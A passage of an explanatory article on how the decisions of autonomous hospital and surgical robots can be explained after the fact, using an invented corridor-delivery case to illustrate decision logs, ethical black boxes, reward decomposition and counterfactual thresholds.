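# Explaining a medical robot's decision after the fact

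## Medical robots that choose their own actions, and one case to explain

A post-hoc explanation is an account, given after a decision, of why it went one way and not another. Hospitals and care homes have started to need these explanations for robots because some of their robots now choose their own movements. A nurse may want to know why a delivery robot arrived late. A family may ask why a robot rolled past a relative who was lying on the floor, and an investigator or a court may ask the same question months later. The explanation can come from the robot's own software or from an engineer who examines its records.

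A post-hoc explanation comes after the action, whereas a concurrent explanation accompanies the action and can still change what happens. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, illustrate the difference with a driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian. If the car announces that it will drive on because it has detected nobody, a passenger can still hit the emergency brake. An account after the crash helps investigators and regulators, but it comes too late to protect the pedestrian. Getting such an account also requires access to the robot, which most passers-by on a pavement do not have afterwards. Access is probably easier in hospitals, where the robot and its operator usually stay within reach.

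A justification is an argument that an action was right or permitted, whereas an explanation is an account of what brought the action about, so a robot's wrong action can still have a good explanation. Someone who asks why a robot did something may want to know the cause or the purpose. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, a survey of the field, use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms for these two questions, "how come?" and "what for?". In their example, someone sends a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The answer to "how come?" is that a younger brother drank the cold one this morning, and the answer to "what for?" is that the user will have a cold drink to take out later. Sakai and Nagai think the purpose matters more to the user, but after an accident the cause is likely to matter at least as much.

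### What the machines decide for themselves

Hospital robots seem to make most of their independent choices while transporting things, not during surgery. CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* reports that Moxi, a wheeled robot with an arm from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, works in 25 American hospitals by the company's count. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, it collects laboratory samples, delivers toiletries and calls its own lift. In a typical errand described in Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026), a staff member swipes a badge, loads a locked bin and enters a destination, and the robot then handles lifts, secure doors and corridor traffic without human help. The Moscow city news agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (mskagency.ru,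 2026) reports that six robots in two of the city's hospitals made more than 4,500 deliveries in the three months from March 2026, including 1,170 on pharmacy routes. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes a NEURA Robotics machine, launched on 30 September, that moves empty beds.

In all these cases a human sets the errand and the robot decides the details, such as when to wait, how to get round a trolley, and when to give up and call for help. The robot's share of the decisions is growing, if the manufacturers are right. When Moxi's manufacturer, Diligent Robotics (2026), announced Moxi 2.0 in August, it conceded that the first generation "often had to move conservatively" and claimed that the new one resolves more situations independently, with the help of a "World Model" that learns from the whole fleet's experience. When a robot resolves a situation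 without calling a human, no human can simply report the reasons for what it did.

Robots that patrol a building at night, and care robots that fetch things or give reminders in a nursing home, would face similar decisions, such as whom to approach and whether to interrupt one task for another. Hands-on nursing is different. David Marshall, the chief nursing executive at Cedars-Sinai, told CBS News that robots could never hold a patient's hand or help someone brush their teeth.

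Surgical robots decide much less for themselves, although they look more impressive. Researchers grade them on a six-level scale adapted from the one for autonomous vehicles. The table below lists the levels as *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes them. It also shows counts from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), for which Lee, Baker and colleagues screened 37,981 records in the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023.

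| Level | What the robot does | Robots in the count by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on its own | outside the count |
| 1 | Assists, and may constrain or correct the surgeon's movements | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out tasks that the surgeon designates, under supervision | 4 |
| 3 | Generates a strategy for the task, under supervision | 3 |
| 4 | Performs an entire procedure under supervision | 0 |
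| 5 | Performs an entire procedure without supervision | 0 |

The da Vinci system belongs at level 1 because the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments follow the surgeon's hands. The three robots at level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Lee and colleagues note that even with these robots, the surgeon reviews the proposed strategy and decides what the machine should execute.

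That count ends in December 2023, but the situation in late 2026 is much the same. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reported in September that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, likewise place most of what is called robotic surgery at level 1, but they disagree with the FDA count at the higher levels. They put bone milling and laser eye surgery at level 4, and they regard the cardiac pacemaker as effectively level 5.

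The disagreement seems to come from what each group grades. Lee and colleagues reserve level 3 for robots that can generate a patient-specific strategy, while Gumbs and colleagues look at whether the surgeon or the machine does the cutting. Gumbs and colleagues also point out that this autonomy is programmed, not learned, which matters more than the label to anyone who has to explain the result. Once the surgeon has validated the plan, the milling robot follows a fixed sequence. Explaining why it removed a particular piece of bone therefore mostly leads back to the plan and the surgeon who approved it.

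Research systems go further. In 2025 a group at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot, SRT-H, had completed all 17 tasks of a gallbladder-removal procedure on each of eight gallbladders. The robot, which had learned from videos of surgeons, identified ducts and arteries, placed clips and cut. It also coped when the experimenters changed its starting position or the look of the tissue. But the organs were outside the body and, as Nordqvist points out, a living patient adds bleeding, moving tissue and complications, and the result remains preclinical.

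Patients may not know how little the robots decide. *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery* (Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail, 2026) surveyed 116 spine patients at one American centre, and 80 (69%) believed that a robot could perform most or all of the operation. In practice, such robots help plan the procedure and line up the screws. The question was about what a robot can do, not about who is in charge, and the sample was small and unusually well educated. Even so, a patient who asks why the robot did something may first need to be told that a surgeon did it.

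### How a robot arrives at an action

According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. People who ask for a robot's reasons are mostly asking about selection. Sometimes they are asking about generation instead, because the best action was never among the options. A policy is the rule or network that selects the robot's next action based on its situation. Engineers can produce a policy in several quite different ways, and the method they use affects what information is available for an explanation.

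A planner works from a model of the task, which lists the possible actions, the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal. For a delivery, the sequence might be to lock the drawer, drive to the lift, ride to the fourth floor, drive to the ward and unlock the drawer. Each step is included because a later step depends on it, and anyone with access to the plan and the model can trace that dependence.

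Simple planners assume that actions have their intended effects. Where outcomes are uncertain, engineers often use a Markov decision process, which is a model made up of states, actions, the probabilities of the outcomes and the rewards attached to them (a reward is just a number, and may be negative). From such a model a program can compute how good each action is in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

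Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′, V(s′) is the highest expected total reward from s′ onward, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q. Often the robot cannot observe the state fully. For example, a camera may pick up a shape on the floor but not show whether the person is hurt. Engineers then use a partially observable version of the model, in which the program assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in.

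Goal-and-plan rules, which researchers usually call belief-desire-intention systems, can work without this arithmetic. A programmer writes a library of plans, each with the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. One rule might be that if the goal is a delivery and a person is lying in the way, the robot halts and calls the ward. While the robot runs, the program compares its stored facts with those conditions and starts a plan that fits. The human terms are shorthand, with "belief" meaning an entry in a database and "desire" meaning an item on a list of goals.

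Nobody writes the rule for a learned policy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, in the world or more often in a simulator, and adjusts a neural network so that actions with better rewards become more likely. Surgical researchers have tried this often enough to fill a systematic review, *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*. In imitation learning, the network copies recorded demonstrations, as SRT-H did with surgeons' videos. Both methods produce a large set of numerical weights, which doesn't include a list of reasons. Sakai and Nagai observe that when an agent has learned without a model of its environment, the only available explanation for an action is that it should maximise the cumulative reward. The same explanation applies to everything the agent does, so the listener learns very little from it.

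A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into robot movements. The same network might follow "bring this to the ward" and then "wait by the door". In surgery, these models are still a prospect. The lead article *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that they will contribute to surgical "co-pilots", with surgeons remaining in charge of the procedure.

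Real robots mix these methods. A delivery robot may plan its route with a classical search while a neural network interprets the camera images, and a learned world model of the kind that Diligent advertises could supply predictions to either a planner or a learned policy. The kind of explanation available depends on which component made the choice in question, so a product label is a poor guide to it.

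The choice was probably one of a series, whichever component made it, and this makes it harder to explain than a classifier's output. A program that labels a chest X-ray takes one image and returns one answer, and an explanation can point to the parts of the image that influenced the answer. The same technique works on a robot's policy network up to a point. It can show which features of the scene influenced the action, as Baier, Keane and colleagues argue in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, but it leaves open how the action serves the longer-term objective and how the robot is to handle what may follow. If a robot stops in a corridor, a nurse can see from a highlighted patch of floor in the camera image what set off the stop, but not how long the stop would last or what would happen to the delivery.

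The robot's objective may itself need explaining, since it can be a goal to reach, a sum of rewards to maximise or a whole pattern of behaviour over time. Execution can also differ from the original decision, because something happens that the robot's model did not include or because the robot changes its plan halfway, and the change then needs explaining too. Baier and colleagues distinguish three things that an explanation can be about: the sequence of decisions and what influenced it, the algorithm that produced it, and the environment as the robot's model represents it. A wrong action could come from any of these. They add that people more readily attribute agency to a system that acts over time than to one that makes single decisions, and that explanations may therefore have to refer to intentions and beliefs. Such explanations are easier to follow, but they can also lead listeners to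 assume that the robot deliberated when it only looked up an action in a table.

### The corridor case

The corridor case is an invented example, small enough to work out by hand. Its numbers do not come from any real robot.

A delivery robot is carrying an urgent antibiotic to a ward when its camera detects a shape on the corridor floor. Its software estimates a 0.7 probability that the shape is a fallen person and a 0.3 probability that nobody has fallen, in which case the shape is perhaps someone kneeling to look for something. The robot can continue on its way, alert staff and go on, or stop and stay.

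Three considerations, or reward components, add up to each action's total score. The first is harm to the person, which counts only if there has been a fall: −100 if the robot continues, −40 if it alerts staff and goes on, and −10 if it stops and stays. Delay of the medicine costs −20 if the robot stops and nothing otherwise. The robot incurs this cost whether or not anyone has fallen. Finally, if nobody has fallen, a false alarm costs −5 when the robot has alerted staff or stopped. The expected total of an action is therefore

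0.7 × harm + delay + 0.3 × false alarm

and the three actions come out as follows.

| Action | Expected harm | Delay | Expected false alarm | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.7 × −100 = −70 | 0 | 0 | **−70** |
| Alert staff and go on | 0.7 × −40 = −28 | 0 | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | **−29.5** |
| Stop and stay | 0.7 × −10 = −7 | −20 | 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 | **−28.5** |

The least bad total is −28.5, so the robot stops.

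Stopping has an expected score 41.5 points higher than continuing but only one point higher than alerting staff. An answer that satisfies someone who asks why the robot did not drive on may therefore not satisfy someone who asks why it did not call for help and keep moving. The alternative the questioner has in mind is called the contrast case. If the person has fallen, the scores are −100 for continuing, −40 for alerting and −30 for stopping. If nobody has fallen, they are 0, −5 and −25, which makes stopping the worst of the three. The robot had to act before anyone knew whether the person had fallen, so an explanation of its decision has to start from the 0.7 probability of a fall and not from what staff found when they arrived.

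This example is simplified. A real robot would look again as it came closer and revise both its estimate and its choice. The −20 for delay stands in for everything that could happen to the patient waiting for the antibiotic, which a full Markov decision process would represent over many later states. The scores also put outcomes for that patient and for the person on the floor on a single scale. A designer had to decide how to weigh them against each other, and the calculation doesn't justify that decision.

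The case also doesn't specify how the robot chose to stop. A robot that runs an explicit decision model would have computed this table. One with a learned policy might stop at the same point without storing any of these numbers. An explanation based on the table would then lack fidelity, because it would not match the process that produced the stop.

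## Fixing the question and securing the record

"Why did it do that?" is hard to answer as it stands. In the corridor case, "that" might mean stopping, waiting for several minutes or not calling for help. An investigator first has to settle which action the question concerns, which alternative the asker has in mind, when the robot made the choice, and who is asking. The ward nurse might want to know why, at 14:32:07, the robot stopped and stayed instead of alerting staff and going on. The investigator can establish this by talking to the nurse, but the answer depends on what the robot stored at 14:32:07, and nobody can later collect data it didn't store then.

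### The alternative in the asker's mind

People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, traces this idea through philosophy and the social sciences. People often ask because they are surprised, so the alternative tends to be what they expected, and knowing it helps an explainer work out what they don't know. Miller retells a story in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton reportedly replied that he did it because the money was there. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

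Miller builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's difference condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Miller's example is a program that labels a bird in a photograph as a crow. The beak and feathers help explain the label, but they don't explain why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", since magpies have them too. A good answer would cite a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring.

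The corridor scores work the same way. Compared with continuing, stopping reduces the expected harm by 63 points (from 70 to 7), but adds penalties of 20 points for the delay and 1.5 for a possible false alarm. "Somebody has probably fallen" is therefore a good answer to "why stop rather than continue?" but a poor one to "why stop rather than alert and go on?", because alerting staff is also a response to a probable fall. Stopping and alerting carry the same false-alarm penalty, so it doesn't affect the second comparison. Stopping reduces the expected harm by 21 points compared with alerting, and the delay penalty is 20. The nurse needs to hear that staying with the person counted for very slightly more than delivering the antibiotic on time.

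An explainer who chooses which alternative to compare a decision with can make a close decision look clear. A manufacturer that explains only why the robot stopped instead of driving on can avoid mentioning that stopping was only slightly preferred to alerting staff. It is safer to let the person asking choose the alternative.

Miller reports the objection that "why P rather than Q?" simply means "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that the second question requires much more, because it calls for a full explanation of why P occurred and another of why Q didn't. For the corridor robot, that would include the charged battery, the working brakes and whoever loaded the medicine, which hardly anyone asking about the stop wants to hear about.

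Sometimes the alternative is something that really happened. A nurse may ask why the robot stopped today but drove past someone kneeling in the same corridor yesterday. Miller calls this a bi-factual question, and uses "counterfactual question" only when the alternative is imagined. Answering a bi-factual question requires the records from both days, and the answer may be an overnight software update.

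### One decision or general behaviour

Many questions about a robot don't concern a particular decision. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, worked with a robot that patrols the rehabilitation unit of a healthcare facility and sends alerts to the nurses' phones, for instance when a patient has fallen. They prepared questions on seven topics inspired by tests with real robots. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, so the mix may not match what nurses would ask.

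Three of the seven published sample questions begin with "why". Two of these ask about the robot's present condition (why it isn't moving and why it is blocked). The third asks why the robot raised no alarm in room 102. It is the only one about a past choice with a clear contrast case, and even then it is unclear which patrol the nurse means. Two other questions ask how the robot works in general, such as how it detects closed doors. The remaining two ask for practical help with resetting the robot and with an overheated motor.

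A manual can answer a question about closed doors, but explaining why the robot raised no alarm in room 102 requires a log. It is easy to mistake a description of the design for an explanation of what happened. "The robot raises an alarm when it detects a patient standing up" may be correct, but it doesn't explain the missing alarm, since the camera may have missed the patient or the robot may never have entered the room. Gebellí and colleagues give a similar example of a kitchen robot asked, "Why didn't you pick the apple?" The answer can differ between occasions, because the apple may be out of reach on one and out of sight on another.

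Their system passes a summary of the robot's last five minutes to a language model, which writes the explanation. That could be enough for a nurse who asks on the spot, but a family that asks a week later would need a saved record.

### Who is asking

The amount of detail that helps one person may confuse another. Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan (2020), in *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot that assists someone with early dementia. Shortly before a family visit, the person starts to mumble. The robot's program checks possible causes, including tiredness, stroke and medication, without finding a convincing one, and then identifies a set of dentures on the table. The robot tells the person only, "You need your dentures to talk with your family." It can give the carer and the family a longer explanation that also covers the unclear speech, the person's healthy appearance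 and the discovery of the dentures.

Even the longer explanation doesn't mention the possibility of a stroke. If the patient had been having one, a doctor would ask why the robot offered dentures instead of calling for help, and the answer would depend on how the program had ruled out a stroke. This hypothetical case suggests that a log should record more than any of the expected listeners would want to hear.

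Accident investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues in *Robot Accident Investigation*. In aviation, investigators keep this work separate from assigning blame, and may use what they collect in a major investigation only to improve safety. Staff are more likely to speak openly on those terms. Someone who asks about the stop to find out whether the hospital was at fault may therefore learn less from the same witnesses, and will depend more on the log.

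### What to record at the time

A decision log is a time-stamped record of a robot's inputs, internal states and choices. To answer the nurse's question, the corridor robot would need to have stored roughly the following.

| Entry | In the corridor case | What its absence would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Camera images and distance readings from before the stop | Whether the shape looked like a person |
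| Estimates | Fall 0.70, no fall 0.30 | How strong the evidence of a fall seemed at that moment |
| Options with their scores | Continue −70, alert −29.5, stop −28.5 | Whether alerting was an option, and how close it came |
| Software version and settings | The program's version and the values for harm, delay and false alarms | Whether a rerun would use the same program |
| Command and movement | "Stop and stay", and the wheel speeds afterwards | Whether the robot carried out what it had selected |

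Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a missing entry by running the decision again to obtain the scores. They need the original images, the exact software and its settings, and the program must always give the same output for the same input. If the log contains only the word "stop" and nobody kept the old software, they can't tell whether the program scored the alert and rejected it or never generated it as an option. The first fault might call for new weights and the second for a new option.

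The log also needs precise probabilities when a decision is this close. With the corridor scores, alerting staff is better than stopping whenever the probability of a fall is below two thirds. A log that rounds to one decimal place would show 0.7 both for an estimate of 0.70, where stopping is better, and for 0.66, where alerting staff is better.

### The ethical black box

Aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones log more than 1,000 parameters. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka have argued that robots need an equivalent. They call it an ethical black box because they consider it irresponsible to deploy social robots without one. They use "social robots" to mean robots that work among people and interact with them. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents the first draft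 of an open standard for the device, which may be software rather than a physical box.

Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The draft also expresses the hope that the black box will let robots immediately answer "Why did you just do that?", but concedes in a footnote that a robot would then have to read its own recorder, which would break the one-way rule.

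The recorder keeps one record identifying the robot and the person responsible for it, one indexing the stored data, and a long series describing the robot's operation. These operational records include fields for motors, battery, touch sensors, microphone, camera, and spoken or typed commands. Nearly all the fields are optional, apart from administrative ones such as the time. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the data that reveals accidental damage. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which would give little protection against someone who altered a record and recalculated the number.

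The draft has one optional field for the robot's decision, which holds a four-digit code and, if available, a reason. Its example of a reason is "obstacle detected". The corridor robot's entry might be "person on floor", which would help someone who asks why it didn't drive on, but not the nurse. The draft has no field for the options the robot rejected or for their scores, although a manufacturer could put them in a field left free for its own use. The robot's version number is optional and appears only in the identifying record, and settings have no field of their own.

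Timing is another weakness for a case like this. The draft suggests storing motor and short-range sensor values every two seconds, and camera images perhaps every ten seconds if the robot moves slowly. At one metre per second, the corridor robot would travel ten metres between images, so the last stored image might not show the shape on the floor. Saving an image whenever the robot changes its action would make more sense.

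When the storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest. A 64-gigabyte recorder saving an image every ten seconds, each about 300 kilobytes as in the draft's example, would hold at most a little over three weeks of continuous running. Someone at the hospital should therefore copy the log at the first sign of a complaint or an injury, before working out exactly what the question is.

The draft standard was an invitation to comment. Winfield himself called it incomplete in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) because it covered only the data and their format.

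### Storing the rejected options

A more recent proposal would fill the gap in the decision field. Temel (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*, describes a design called TRACE, in which the robot stores a "justified action" each time it makes a decision:

a* = ⟨cmd, A_alt, R, CF⟩

Here cmd is the command, A_alt the set of alternatives considered, R the rationale for the selection, and CF the set of counterfactual conditions, meaning changes that would have led to another action. Other parts of the record link the decision to particular sensor readings. "Justified" means only that the record includes a rationale, not that the action was right.

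In one of Temel's simulations, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The stored rationale gives that distance and a collision risk of 0.70. According to the stored conditions, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and would have continued if the risk had been below 0.2. A similar record for the corridor robot would list the alert among the alternatives, with its score of −29.5, and show that the robot would have alerted staff and continued if the probability of a fall had been below 0.67. With this record, an engineer could answer the nurse in a minute or two.

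The evidence for TRACE is thin. Temel ran 500 decision cycles in a simulated warehouse and reports that 98.1% were "reconstructable". But the measure requires only that the log contain an action, some alternatives and a rationale, so a robot that stored the same invented rationale every time would score 100%. The percentage also doesn't match the paper's count of 23 incomplete records out of 500, which would make it 95.4%. Both figures mostly reflect the failure rates Temel wrote into the simulation, such as a 2% chance that a rationale would be cut short. The comparison with other explanation methods uses estimates of what they could do, because Temel didn't run them.

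Storage is probably not a serious obstacle for a hospital. Temel estimates 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision at ten decisions a second, or 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes per robot per day. Temel worries about fleets of 100,000 robots, but a single robot would accumulate roughly 300 to 750 gigabytes in six months, the retention period Temel takes from the EU's AI Act, and an ordinary hard disk can hold that. Records this small can't include camera images, which would need separate storage.

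Some robots have no alternatives to store, which is a harder problem. TRACE has a separate layer that generates and compares candidate actions, but a learned network that turns camera images directly into movements may never represent "alert staff and go on" as an option. Any list of alternatives for such a robot would have to come from a later analysis of the network, and the log should mark it as such.

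### Three staged accidents

Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues in RoboTIPS, a British research project, have tested black boxes in staged accidents with real investigators. In the first, Pepper, a humanoid robot, played a care robot. RoboTIPS (2025) reports that after a pilot in April 2022, five volunteers acted out the full accident with the robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory that July. An expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety inspected the scene, questioned the witnesses and examined the robot's logs. They correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. The project's announcement does not separate the findings that came from the logs from those that came from the witnesses, so it is hard to judge how much the black box contributed.

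A second investigation, in June 2023, concerned a girl's attachment to a toy dog whose behaviour changed because of a software virus. The team staged only the inquiry, for ethical and practical reasons. The investigators again found the cause.

The third is the most informative, although it was set in a warehouse rather than a hospital. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, used a powered frame that supports the wearer's arms, which its manufacturer designed for rehabilitation. In the story, a worker named Paul gets into a scuffle with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting without a supervisor. A box then drops on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

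Volunteers played Paul, Mike, a second supervisor, a manager and a paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert. Only the volunteer who played Paul knew the whole story beforehand. The two investigators arrived after the performance and knew only the type of robot.

The black box recorded twelve values every second: six from the muscle sensors and the commands based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. At the time of Paul's accident every value dropped to zero, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. This was correct, as the organisers had disconnected it. The log showed no arm movements during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul hadn't pushed Mike, but the investigators couldn't be confident because a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log.

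Much of the explanation came from people. No sensor recorded the argument, the manager's advice to stop working or the reason Paul was alone. Paul also said that the device had stopped responding when he tried to protect his face, which supports the finding of a power loss. His account is useful because Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence but later acknowledge that a broken recorder could also produce them. They recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is powered up and working.

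The investigators, who had no exoskeleton specialist on the team, also found the log hard to read. They asked for a tool that would plot the values over time or play them back as an animation. A hospital that buys robots with black boxes would benefit from asking who will be able to interpret the data.

None of the three cases tested whether a log can explain a choice between options. Pepper followed a predefined script, the toy dog had a virus and the exoskeleton lost power. The investigations support using logs alongside witnesses to establish that something went wrong. But the corridor robot worked as designed, and its log would have to explain a one-point difference between two reasonable actions.

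Afterwards, the exoskeleton investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask more specific questions. They also saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive even when it is incomplete. In the corridor case, an investigator who starts with −28.5 and −29.5 might never ask whether a nurse was already on the way to the person on the floor.

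## Explaining a choice made by a planner or an explicit decision model

Some robots decide what to do by calculating with a model that an engineer can read, such as a list of actions with their conditions and effects, or a table of probabilities and rewards. If the hospital has kept the version that was running at 14:32:07, engineers can investigate the stop by changing one number, running the program again and seeing whether the robot still stops. Because the model helped produce the action, an explanation drawn from it is more likely to reflect how the robot decided, although a careless reader can still misinterpret the model.

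Explaining a single step in a plan may not require an experiment. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a well-known way to answer "why is this action in the plan?", which is to trace the chain of later actions that depend on it. One could do this for the delivery robot's drive to the lift. The chain shows what the action contributes to the goal, but not why the planner chose it over another action that would also have led to the goal. Explaining that choice requires comparing the two.

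### Splitting the score by component

The nurse's answer, that staying with the person narrowly outweighed the delay, came from comparing the considerations one at a time. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, make this into a general method. They give each reward component c its own score, Q_c(s, a), which is the total that the robot can expect in that component if it takes action a in state s. The component scores add up to the ordinary Q(s, a). To compare two actions, one subtracts component by component:

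Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list of differences a reward difference explanation.

| Component | Stopping compared with continuing | Stopping compared with alerting and going on |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the person | +63 | +21 |
| Delay of the medicine | −20 | −20 |
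| False alarm | −1.5 | 0 |
| Total | **+41.5** | **+1** |

With three components, the nurse can read the whole list. For robots with many more, the same paper defines a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the reasons for the choice that are needed to outweigh the reasons against it.

The method works only if the score is a sum and somebody has divided it into meaningful parts. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the designer dividing the score before a learning robot starts to learn. With an explicit model, engineers can divide it afterwards, provided the parts are still stored separately. If the designer stored only "−30 for stopping when someone has fallen", nobody can tell from the number that 10 points were for harm and 20 for delay.

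The names of the parts also affect how a listener understands the calculation. The delay penalty stands for the risk to another patient, so "harm to the person on the floor +21, risk to the patient waiting −20" is a fairer description than "harm +21, delay −20", which sounds as though the robot weighed a person against a timetable.

A less visible problem arises when the component scores are based on different future behaviour. Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrate this with an older learning method, HRA, which trains each component as if it were the only one. They tested it on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure. On the square directly below the treasure, the program should have moved up, but it kept moving right into a wall until the game ended. The component scores revealed the cause. The score for gold was calculated as if the program would fetch the gold later, and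 the score for treasure as if it would still take the treasure, so the sum counted both.

The corridor robot could go wrong in the same way if it were free to leave after stopping. Suppose the harm score were calculated as if the robot would stay with the person, and the delay score as if it would leave at once. Stopping would then appear to carry penalties of 7 for harm, 0 for delay and 1.5 for a possible false alarm. It would beat alerting by 21 points instead of one, and the nurse would hear that the decision had been easy. Juozapaitis and colleagues avoid this by updating every component on the assumption that the program will next take the action with the best total score. They prove that the component scores then converge to the correct values if the program stores them in a table. They also tested the method with neural networks, but did not prove that the scores converge there.

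Even a correct list can leave out how a score was calculated. The 21 points for harm are 0.7 × 30, but the list doesn't show the 0.7, so it doesn't help an investigator who suspects that the camera misjudged the shape. The 2022 survey says that such explanations may help laypeople understand a robot's objectives, but that people need further steps before they can act on them. Several research groups have since combined score differences with other kinds of explanation, according to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later survey with the same title.

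### Finding where the choice would change

A counterfactual threshold is the value at which a different action becomes best. To find the thresholds for the fall estimate, write p for the probability of a fall. The three totals are then:

Continue: −100p

Alert and go on: −40p − 5(1 − p) = −5 − 35p

Stop and stay: −10p − 20 − 5(1 − p) = −25 − 5p

Stopping is better than alerting when −25 − 5p > −5 − 35p, which simplifies to p > 2/3. Alerting is better than continuing when −5 − 35p > −100p, which simplifies to p > 1/13. The robot therefore continues if its estimate is below 1/13 (about 0.08), alerts staff if it is between 1/13 and 2/3, and stops if it is above 2/3.

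An engineer could tell the nurse that the robot estimated a 70% chance of a fall, and that it would have alerted staff and gone on if the estimate had been below about 67%. This is probably more useful to her than "+1", because she can judge whether a camera in a dim corridor is accurate to within three or four percentage points. She also learns that the robot would have ignored the shape only if it had estimated a chance of a fall close to zero.

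The other numbers have thresholds too. In the table below, each number changes while the rest stay as they were.

| Number in the model | Value used | The choice changes if it is | The robot would then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | 20 | above 21 | alert and go on |
| Harm after a fall if the robot alerts | 40 | below about 38.6 | alert and go on |
| Harm after a fall if the robot stays | 10 | above about 11.4 | alert and go on |
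| Harm after a fall if the robot continues | 100 | below about 40.7 | continue |
| Cost of a false alarm | 5 | above about 143 | continue |

A designer who had set the cost of delay 6% higher would have built a robot that didn't stop. The false-alarm cost, by contrast, could be 28 times as high without making any difference. An argument about the weights should therefore concentrate on delay and on the harm that follows an alert. (Who ought to set them is a moral question.)

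The table changes one number at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when two change together. Stopping scores 30p − d more than alerting staff, where p is the estimate and d is the penalty for delay. The robot would still stop if only p changed to 0.68 or only d changed to 20.5. With both changes it would alert staff, because 30p would be 20.4, which is less than 20.5. A real model may have hundreds of numbers, which is too many to list every combination. Whoever writes the explanation has to pick a few, and could pick the ones that make the decision look robust.

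Thresholds show what the robot would have chosen, not what would have happened next. A family may ask whether their mother would have been found sooner if the robot had called for help. According to *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), a Markov decision process can predict future states and help choose actions, but it isn't enough to answer this kind of question about a particular past occasion.

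Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of quick help whether the robot stops or alerts staff. The robot stopped, and help came quickly. Perhaps a nurse was free and would have come just as quickly after an alert. Or perhaps she came only because she saw the robot blocking the corridor, and an alert would have had only a 50% chance of bringing quick help. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires a structural causal model, a set of equations that specifies how the action and chance circumstances together produce the outcome. The corridor model has no such equations, so although it supports the claim that the robot would have alerted staff, it doesn't support the claim that the person needing help would have been found sooner.

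### Forcing the alternative into the plan

Thresholds are convenient when a program has scored a handful of options, but a planner may produce one sequence of many steps without scoring the alternatives that people ask about. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes software that turns a person's question into a constraint requiring the planner to do what that person expected. The software adds the constraint to the planning model, the planner solves the altered model, and the person compares the new plan with the old one. They can then ask another question, which adds another constraint.

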